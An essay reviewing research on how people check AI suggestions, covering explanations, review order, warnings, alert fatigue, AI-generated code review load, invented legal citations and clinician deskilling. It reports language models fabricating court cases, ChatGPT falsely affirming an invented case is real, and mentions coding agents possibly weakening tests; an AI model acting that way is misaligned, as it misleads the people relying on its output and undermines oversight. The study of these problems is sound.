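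An explanation can highlight the part of a text that supports the machine's answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. Software classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The praise does support that answer, so a reader who looks only at the highlighted words will probably agree with it. To find the error, she has to read the rest of the review, which is the task she wanted help with.

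A highlight on a scan is more useful if the doctor can recognise what is in the highlighted area, but it gives her no information about the areas the software didn't highlight. If the highlight for a lung diagnosis falls outside the lung, she knows that the software relied on the wrong part of the scan. The diagnosis may still be right, so she has to read the scan herself before she can reject it.

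A list of risk factors can't verify a 12% risk for one patient, so by Fok and Weld's standard it is the least useful of the three explanations. But a doctor may see from the list that the score counted another patient's admission, and she can then correct the input. Fok and Weld allow for partial verification, and checking the inputs is a valuable form of it.

### Rationales and sources from language models

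Experiments on language models also test this argument. Kim and colleagues asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Participants saw answers from a fictitious language model, with or without a rationale and links to three sources. Half of the answers were wrong.

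The last column of the table gives the share of questions that participants answered correctly overall, calculated from the published rates.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

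A rationale made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong, as in Bansal's experiment. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as expected from Fok and Weld's argument. Adding a rationale to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

Even so, people with sources did barely better than chance, probably mainly because few of them opened the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and people opened one for only 28% of the wrong answers that came with sources alone. If the sources affected only the people who opened them, agreement among those people must have fallen by about 36 percentage points to produce the overall fall of ten, so the sources worked well for them. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those that language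 models cite.

Three of the 12 rationales for wrong answers were self-contradictory, so people could see the error without opening anything. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that had contradictory rationales, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three such questions, the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves. The high rate of agreement is more worrying than the difference, because the contradictory rationales showed that the answers were wrong.

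Experts have more knowledge to check an explanation against. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

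When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard output. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. With the list of five, radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time, so seeing alternatives did not protect them. These comparisons are approximate because the wrong cases were not identical in the three groups.

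Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15, and the extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. An analysis that allowed for the model's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning itself may also have helped. Perhaps it made correct diagnoses more convincing, which is a different benefit from helping radiologists spot wrong ones.

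### Stated uncertainty

Showing the software's confidence can improve decisions, even though it doesn't let anyone verify an answer. Someone who knows that the software is unsure can spend more effort on that case, though she still has to find the answer herself. In Bansal's experiment, people who saw a suggestion and its confidence did better than both the software alone and people working alone, and adding explanations did not improve their results further. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, because they ask what an explanation adds to a suggestion and its confidence.

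This helps only if the software is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The confidence scores from the model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews were unreliable at first, so they had to adjust them against cases with known answers. A language model can also mislead reviewers by sounding certain about a false statement.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on how people respond to errors by language models. They report that highlighting the words a model is least confident about can change what people do. In another experiment, adjusting the model's explanations to match its internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy. Other results are mixed, and Kim and colleagues summarize earlier work as finding that some ways of expressing uncertainty help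 and others do not.

Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most of these experiments measure whether people relied on an answer, but few directly measure whether they doubted it or tried to check it. A statement of uncertainty might reduce agreement with wrong answers only because it reduces agreement with all answers. The sources in Kim's experiment did not have this problem, since they also raised agreement with right answers.

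## Arranging the check: who decides first, and what the reviewer is told

An organisation that buys a tool can often decide when a suggestion appears, what reviewers learn about the tool beforehand and how much work a correction takes, even though it usually can't make the suggestions more accurate or the explanations easier to verify. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on volunteers rather than professionals, and every arrangement that reduced one kind of error made something else worse.

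### Who decides first

The machine can show its suggestion immediately, on request, or only after the reviewer has recorded her own judgement. If she records her judgement first, she can't have copied it from the machine, and any disagreement between the two is easy to see. The manufacturers' procedure for CAD relies on this order.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared the three arrangements in two experiments, each with 20 volunteers who had no training in reading mammograms. Each volunteer saw 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement, 100 of which contained a cancer. The simulated software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and marked nothing for the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

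| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: marks at once | 26% | 30% |
| First experiment: marks on request | 32% | 17% |
| Second experiment: marks at once | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second experiment: search first, then marks | 21% | No significant difference |

When volunteers had to ask for the marks, they did so in only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. At the rates in the table, showing marks only on request would lead people to miss six more cancers per 1,000 images but raise 117 fewer false alarms. That is an improvement unless a miss does at least about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be the case in cancer screening. Asking for the marks did not make people more critical of them. On healthy images with a false mark, volunteers raised more false alarms when they had asked to see the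 mark than when it appeared automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were already unsure.

Searching first reduced misses without adding false alarms, but the reduction came mainly from cancers where the software had marked the wrong place. For cancers with no mark, the difference was not significant. Deciding first therefore seems to protect people better from a misleading mark than from a missing one. However, volunteers who had searched first missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the marks appeared from the start. Some evidently kept their answer of "no cancer" even after the software showed them a mark on the cancer.

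The volunteers worked very fast, taking about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and half a second over their second in the search-first condition. They also looked at every image twice in that condition, and no group looked twice without marks, so part of the improvement may have come from the second look.

A reader who knows the marks are coming may also search less carefully beforehand. Kunar cites a 2019 eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image when searching before CAD than when they had no CAD. She thinks her own results count against this worry, but they don't settle it. She compared searching first with seeing the marks from the start, and searching first could be better than that even if the first search is poorer than a search without CAD.

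Order matters outside medicine too. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. When people read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion. Reading the reviews first can therefore protect people from a wrong summary, but it can also keep them from benefiting from a correct one.

The biggest drawback of deciding before seeing the machine's suggestion is the extra time it takes. A mammogram reader has to examine the whole image anyway, so recording her opinion before she sees the software's marks adds little work. But someone reviewing a drafted letter would have to write the letter themselves to form a complete judgement first.

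### Forcing people to think

Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt quick judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such devices, called *cognitive forcing functions*, with AI suggestions. They argued that people rarely think through each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form a general rule about when to follow the tool, so a good explanation helps little unless something makes them read it.

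In their experiment, 199 participants recruited online looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose the best low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In the simple designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds, depending on the design.

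| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion, and 48% of people using them followed the wrong suggestion, compared with 64% in the simple designs. But they still did far worse on those meals than people with no AI.

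Forcing did not improve accuracy over all the meals, which suggests that it made people less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply that in those cases people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the difference is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would gain about one correct answer in every 100 and lose nearly five. An employer might still accept that if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

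Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. They base this on correlations, in which better performance against wrong suggestions went with less trust in the system and less desire to use it. The average ratings differed much less. On a five-point scale of wanting to use the system often, the forcing designs scored 3.62 and the simple ones 3.78, not a significant difference, though people did find the forcing designs more complex. A session of about 15 minutes also can't show whether staff would tolerate a 30-second delay on every case for a year.

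The benefits were also uneven. The researchers divided participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much a person enjoys hard thinking. On meals where the AI was wrong, high scorers got both the ingredient and its replacement right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. When only the ingredient had to be right, both groups improved by similar amounts. As with alerting thresholds, the design that works best on average may not suit every reviewer.

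The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer recording an answer first to a simple delay. There is reason to be wary of the button, because Kunar's volunteers left about two thirds of the marks unseen.

### What a warning changes

Warnings are very easy to add but have modest effects. In Skitka's flight simulator, putting the word "Verify" beside each directive made no measurable difference.

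Three experiments with simulated CAD, each on 40 untrained volunteers, tested whether stronger wording helps. In the first, half the volunteers read that the marks help people find cancers, and half read that using them incorrectly was likely to make people miss cancers. The two groups made about the same number of errors.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave one group a much stronger warning, telling them that the marks were often wrong and that they should ignore them. They told the comparison group to use the marks. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a mark. When the mark was right, they did as well as the comparison group. Half of the images contained a cancer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with cancers in only 10% of images, the strong warning still reduced false alarms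 but no longer significantly reduced misses.

Strong warnings can work, but these results are hard to put into practice, because a hospital that wanted its radiologists to ignore the marks would switch the software off. The comparison group was encouraged to use the marks, which may explain part of the difference. None of the warnings measurably helped people find cancers that had no mark, which fits Skitka's finding that explaining the two kinds of error reduced only commission errors.

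Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff, such as service chatbots. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers have tried. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

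To correct a machine's error, a reviewer has to doubt the answer, check it, find the error and act on it. A general warning such as "This draft may contain errors" only encourages doubt, and gives her no reason to check one sentence before another. A more specific warning, such as "These drafts often list medicines that the patient has stopped taking", also helps her decide where to look. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which telling people where a system tends to fail helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. They call the approach promising but say the evidence is limited, and few studies of any kind have tested organisations' own advisers in real use.

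Specific warnings take more work, because somebody has to collect the tool's errors and revise the warning whenever the developers change the model. They may also draw the reviewer's attention away from unlisted errors.

### How much work a correction takes

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort. Each person saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, with a value supposedly extracted by AI, and decided whether the value was right. Half only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one.

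The researchers call the effect on corrections weak. The extra work of entering the right value made participants less willing to object, and they also rejected fewer values that were right. They were no less accurate overall, making the right decision 68% of the time compared with 66% for participants who only had to mark errors, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the participants.

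One possible reason is that looking for a better value tests the objection. Someone who suspects a figure but can't find another one in the table may realise that the figure was right. So a small amount of work can be useful if it would expose a mistaken objection, which writing a justification may not do.

The accuracy figure also gives both errors equal weight. In an office where a wrong value does much more harm than a needless correction, the easier form could be better even though it produces slightly more mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those the first rejects. The judges then have no extra work to avoid, but the organisation pays a second person to look at each rejected case.

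A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy, and it did not matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. The kind of error mattered a great deal. People caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules about which emissions count. An easier form would not help much with those, because the reviewers didn't know enough to see them.

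The people with less favourable attitudes to AI let fewer errors stand and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so the result doesn't show that making staff more sceptical would improve their work.

### When a required check becomes a ritual

An employer might make a check compulsory if people skip it when it is optional. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose compulsory checks for accountants, but concede that these may become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. They do not test either objection.

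The first is easy to believe, because Bainbridge noticed that operators could fill in a log without taking in the numbers, and a reviewer can fill in "own assessment" in the same way. The record will not show whether this happened. In Kunar's search-first condition, every image has two recorded answers, whether the volunteer thought again or just pressed the same key. Most images had no mark, so half a second may have been enough for the second answer, but having that answer on record does not show how carefully anybody looked.

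*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides some evidence on the second objection. Its 27 participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from one to five before seeing an AI system's answer. The researchers analysed 206 cases where the two answers differed. The more confident participants were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). If that ratio applies to each point on the scale, a person who would switch half the time at a confidence of three would switch about 37% of the time at four and 25% at five.

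The analysis allowed for whether each answer was right, so better answers do not explain why confident people kept theirs. But the researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data. It shows that confident people tend to keep their answers, but because everybody in it had answered first, it cannot show whether recording an answer makes them more likely to keep it. Kunar's comparison is more direct evidence that deciding first has a drawback, because her volunteers missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they had searched first.

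A reviewer who holds on to her first view does the most harm when the machine is right in most disagreements, and little harm when she is usually right. Letting somebody else settle the disagreements can limit the harm, as Kunar suggests for images where the marks appear after the first reading. This adds a lot of work if disagreements are common.

These objections are good reasons to require few checks and keep them short, but weaker reasons to require none, because people who see a suggestion immediately can be misled by it even when no step is compulsory.

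### A design for drafted discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. A ward doctor who has looked after the patient reviews each draft. She will recognise many errors because she knows the patient, and she can find others by checking the record. An omission is harder to notice because the draft reads just as well without the missing fact.

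In Huang and colleagues' design, an accountant records her own estimate, sees the model's output with links to its sources, checks it against them and then writes down her own conclusion. This is a useful pattern, although they have not shown that it improves judgement. A ward doctor can't do all of this for every letter, because writing her own version first would make the machine's draft pointless.

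Before she sees the draft, I would have her write a short list of the main diagnosis, any medicines the ward has started, stopped or changed, and anything the family doctor has to do. The draft would then appear beside her list, with each statement linked to the relevant entry in the record. If she has listed a blood test for next week and the draft doesn't mention it, she can spot the omission by comparing the two.

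The hospital would tell doctors which errors it has recently found in its own drafts, instead of giving the general warning. A doctor could reject a sentence with one click. A ward pharmacist would correct rejected sentences about medicines, so reporting those errors would not give the doctor more work. The doctor would still have to correct other rejected sentences herself. Accepting a sentence would need no written justification, because doctors would soon paste in the same one every time.

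If the list takes a doctor two minutes per draft and leads her to catch one extra serious error in every 40 drafts, the hospital uses 80 minutes of doctors' time for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile if the error is a wrong dose of a blood thinner but hard to justify if it is a wrong ward name, so the list covers only the diagnosis, medicines and follow-up.

The hospital should decide in advance how it would find out if the design was failing. If doctors finish their lists in a few seconds, or write much the same list for every patient, the list has become a formality. If a pharmacist checks a sample of disagreements about medicines and finds that the draft was usually right when the doctor overruled it, the list is making doctors too attached to their first view. Neither test would reveal a fact that both the doctor and the draft had left out. To find such omissions, somebody has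 to compare a sample of finished letters with the full record. The hospital could also plant errors.

The most important test is whether the list reduces errors. The hospital could randomly assign patients to have their letters reviewed with or without it, then have an expert who doesn't know which letters had a list check 400 from each group for serious errors. If 40 letters reviewed without a list had a serious error, compared with 20 reviewed with one, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 letters in each group, a difference of ten against five would be weak evidence. If the larger trial found no worthwhile reduction, the hospital should drop the list and save doctors the two minutes it takes.

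## Keeping reviewers able to check: volume and skill

A two-minute list adds little work to one discharge summary, but a hospital that discharges 90 patients a day would need three hours of doctors' time each day for the lists. A check that works well in a trial can fail in daily use because reviewers may get too many suggestions to check, or may lose the skill they need to check them well.

### The arithmetic of a queue

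Reviewers can keep up only if

*suggestions per day × minutes per proper check ≤ minutes available for checking*

Suppose four programmers each set aside two hours a day to review their colleagues' code, for a total of 480 minutes. Their team produces 20 changes a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, so they need only 300 minutes. Then the team starts using AI, and its output doubles to 40 changes a day. Reviewing them all properly would take 600 minutes a day. The reviewers can finish only 32, so eight changes join a queue each day. After 20 working days, 160 changes are waiting.

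The team can limit its output to 32 changes a day, find more time for review, let eight changes a day through unreviewed, or spend 12 minutes on each change instead of 15. The last option is the easiest to drift into, because the records still show 40 approvals a day and nobody sees that each review is three minutes shorter.

Delays grow even before reviewers run out of time, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is the average time per check multiplied by the ratio of the reviewer's busy time to her free time. If she is busy 45% of the time and each check takes 15 minutes on average, a change waits about 12 minutes. If the work doubles and she is busy 90% of the time, it waits two and a quarter hours. She then has a reason to hurry, because colleagues are waiting for her all day.

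### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software has had this problem for decades. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts, going ahead with the prescription despite the warning. Researchers call the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many of them *alert fatigue*.

An override may be the right decision, so Karen Nanji and colleagues had experts judge samples of overrides. In a 2014 study of outpatient clinics, clinicians overrode 53% of alerts, and the experts considered about half of those overrides appropriate. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients, clinicians overrode 73% of alerts, and the experts considered about 60% of those overrides appropriate. By these figures, clinicians wrongly dismissed roughly 25% to 30% of all alerts.

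The outpatient clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with poor kidney function at almost the same rate, about 78%. But 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. If a hospital switched off the alerts its doctors overrode most often, it would therefore lose some of the alerts they most needed to read.

Wrongly overriding a warning can harm patients. In a 2018 study of intensive care by Adrian Wong and colleagues, actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 16 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and about three of every 100 appropriate ones. In his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), the physician Robert Wachter describes how his hospital gave a 16-year-old 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The software warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about the dose, but they dismissed the warning, which looked much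 like the many trivial ones they saw every day.

Hospitals have tried showing fewer alerts, with mixed results. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones. Doctors there accepted 29% of the alerts that interrupted them, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They also accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34%, but the software did not let them proceed otherwise, so that figure doesn't measure their attention.

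Allan Simpao and colleagues reported in 2015 that after a children's hospital switched off some of its drug interaction alerts, pharmacists overrode fewer of the remaining ones, while prescribers overrode as many as before. Perhaps the prescribers still saw too many alerts, or had already learned not to read them. Either way, cutting alerts saves time, but it may not be enough to make people read the rest.

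Making an alert nearly impossible to override can also be dangerous. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of such an alert, which warned doctors against combining the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors dropped the second drug in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

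### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before the change becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review on average.

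| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If the first column describes early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total 3.1 times as large. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment doubled. We should expect this pattern if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give, though a reviewer can also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

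The queue slowed, much as the arithmetic suggests. In 2026, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a commented human review took at least 73 hours from start to finish, up from about 63 before the rise. Average delays across the company fell again only because more changes bypassed this kind of review. The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. If reviewing time grew in proportion, a 15-minute review would take 26 minutes, and the four programmers in the invented team could review only 18 changes a day, fewer than they handled before they had AI.

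Yet the share of pull requests merged hardly changed, and neither did the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change. The merge rate, like any acceptance rate, is weak evidence of the quality of review. The revert rate is better evidence, because people revert changes that turn out to be harmful. If the new arrangements had let through many changes that quickly broke the product, reverts should have become more common.

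But the revert rate can stay nearly flat even when reviewers catch far fewer defects. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious but slow-acting defect, such as a security hole, and that developers eventually revert one in ten of the defective changes that get through. They also revert 20 changes per 1,000 for unrelated reasons. If reviewers catch half of the defects, there will be 21 reverts per 1,000 changes. If they catch none, there will be 22.

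A flat rate also doesn't show who or what caught the errors. The AI tools may have made up for weaker human checking, or automated tests may already have been catching most of the serious errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but no more serious ones. That is a reason not to assume that the AI reviews caught what people no longer caught.

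He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging another change. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test would not count a repair made by someone else or a month later. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out a slower decline.

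This was one company, unusually keen on AI and with no limit on spending. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no trace of AI. Reviewers may have paid less attention, but wordier code would also lower the figure.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that in the median project almost nothing is merged without review. Both can be true because a few projects can account for most of the unreviewed changes. If nine projects each review all ten of their agent-written changes and a tenth reviews none of its 140, 61% of the changes have no review,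 but the median project reviews everything. A maintainer may also read a change without leaving a comment, so some changes with no recorded review may have been checked.

Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which ones to skip. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, these projects merged 69% of agent-written changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Deciding in advance is better than leaving the choice to each tired reviewer, but leaving tests unread is risky because if an agent weakens a test, the test may no longer catch the agent's next mistake.

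### Invented cases in court

The number of citations to check doesn't explain why lawyers file documents that cite cases a language model has invented. A brief might cite 20 cases, and it takes about a minute to confirm that each one exists. Yet in November 2025, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, listed about 500 court decisions about invented citations and other AI fabrications. By the end of that year it listed more than 700. The database includes only fabrications that a court noticed, so the true number must be higher. We can't use it to work out how often filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many people draft filings with AI. Many entries involve people without lawyers, who may not know how to look up a case.

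Judges have missed invented cases too. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce dispute because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the judge signed it. The lawyer defended it on appeal with a brief whose citations were mostly invented or irrelevant, and the appeals court fined her $2,500.

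A federal judge in Mississippi, Henry Wingate, had to replace one of his orders in July 2025 because it misquoted a state law and named the wrong plaintiffs. He later told the Senate that a law clerk had drafted it with an AI tool and that the draft had gone onto the public record before the usual review. His staff must now have a second clerk review every draft and must attach a printed copy of each case it cites. The printed copies are a sensible addition because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and a reviewer can easily see when a copy is missing.

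People skip such a quick check partly because it usually finds nothing. Suppose one citation in 200 is invented. A brief with 20 citations then has about a 10% chance of containing an invented one, so a lawyer who never checks will file about ten briefs on average, saving more than three hours, before one contains an invented citation. An invented citation also looks like a real one, with party names, a volume and a page number. When a document passes through several hands, each person can assume that someone else has checked it.

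Others check a tool's output by asking the tool itself, which can't work because the answer isn't independent evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case of this kind, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had given him was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

Software can look up citations in a legal database without relying on anyone's diligence, but a lawyer still has to judge whether each case supports the argument.

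### Does using the tool weaken the reviewer?

A reviewer with plenty of time still needs the skill to recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible adenomas on her screen. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

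Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), according to *Augmentation or erosion?* The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

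Once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned each colonoscopy to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. This rules out the explanation that doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas and left the others for unaided examinations. But the comparison between the two periods, one autumn and the following winter during the pandemic, was not randomised, so the patients may have differed.

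The doctors were also much busier. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. In the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload, a different mix of patients or doctors who had become less attentive in general would lower the second period's rates both with and without AI.

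Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. Doctors may instead have made less effort when the tool was off. The researchers suggest, as quoted in Scientific American, that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI. Lost skill should get worse over years of use, while reduced effort might appear within weeks and disappear if the hospital withdrew the tool. Researchers could distinguish the two by following the same doctors for longer.

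*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. The Polish doctors were all experienced, so their results may not apply to beginners. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since taken up the question in a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience.

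Using the tool may even help trainees learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But they compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

### What people learn from a corrected word

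Many people suspect that autocorrect has ruined their spelling. *Tools That Teach Too* (Fleming, 2019) tested the short-term effects in five experiments with 18 to 126 participants each. Participants corrected misspelled passages without help, then with a tool, then without help again.

In the first experiment, people who had used Microsoft Word's spelling checker left 37% fewer errors in the final test than people who had used its autocorrect. But autocorrect had also corrected fewer of the words, so its users had seen fewer correct spellings. When Fleming built tools that nearly always supplied the right word, the two groups learned about equally well.

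The largest experiment included a group that had no help in the middle stage and a group that copied a correct text. The table shows how many more or fewer words each group spelled correctly in the final test than the group that had no help, after adjusting for first scores.

| Middle stage | Words spelled correctly afterwards |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.0 |
| Copied a correct text | 2.3 times as many |
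| Ordinary spelling checker | 2.8 times as many |
| Autocorrect | 2.9 times as many |
| Checker that showed the right spelling but made the user edit the word | 3.8 times as many |

Only the last group did significantly better than the people who copied a correct text. Its members had to find the difference between the two spellings. This takes a few seconds per word, and ordinary software could easily offer it as an option.

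These results are reassuring about a single session but are weak evidence about years of use. The final test came minutes later and used the same words, and the people without help had never seen the correct spellings. Fleming also measured whether people had learned particular words, not whether they would still look for errors after software had found them for a decade.

Learning a new skill with AI may be different, because the tool can do the work that a person would learn from. In a randomised trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without one scored 67%. A programmer who has never understood the library is less able to review code that uses it.

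### Practice without the tool

The obvious remedy is to work without the tool some of the time. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues provides some evidence about which skills need the practice. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. Pilots who normally followed what the automation was doing more closely seemed to manage these tasks better. If reviewers are similar, staying mentally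 involved while using the tool may help them more than an occasional day without it.

The Polish study gives another reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it (648 of 1,382), which is far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. Their unaided detection rate still fell, though it might have fallen further without that practice. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

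If the tool works, patients examined in unaided sessions lose its benefit. Practising on past cases with known answers avoids this and gives doctors prompt feedback, including on cases the tool missed. It suits mammograms and pathology slides better than colonoscopy, where part of the skill is handling the camera.

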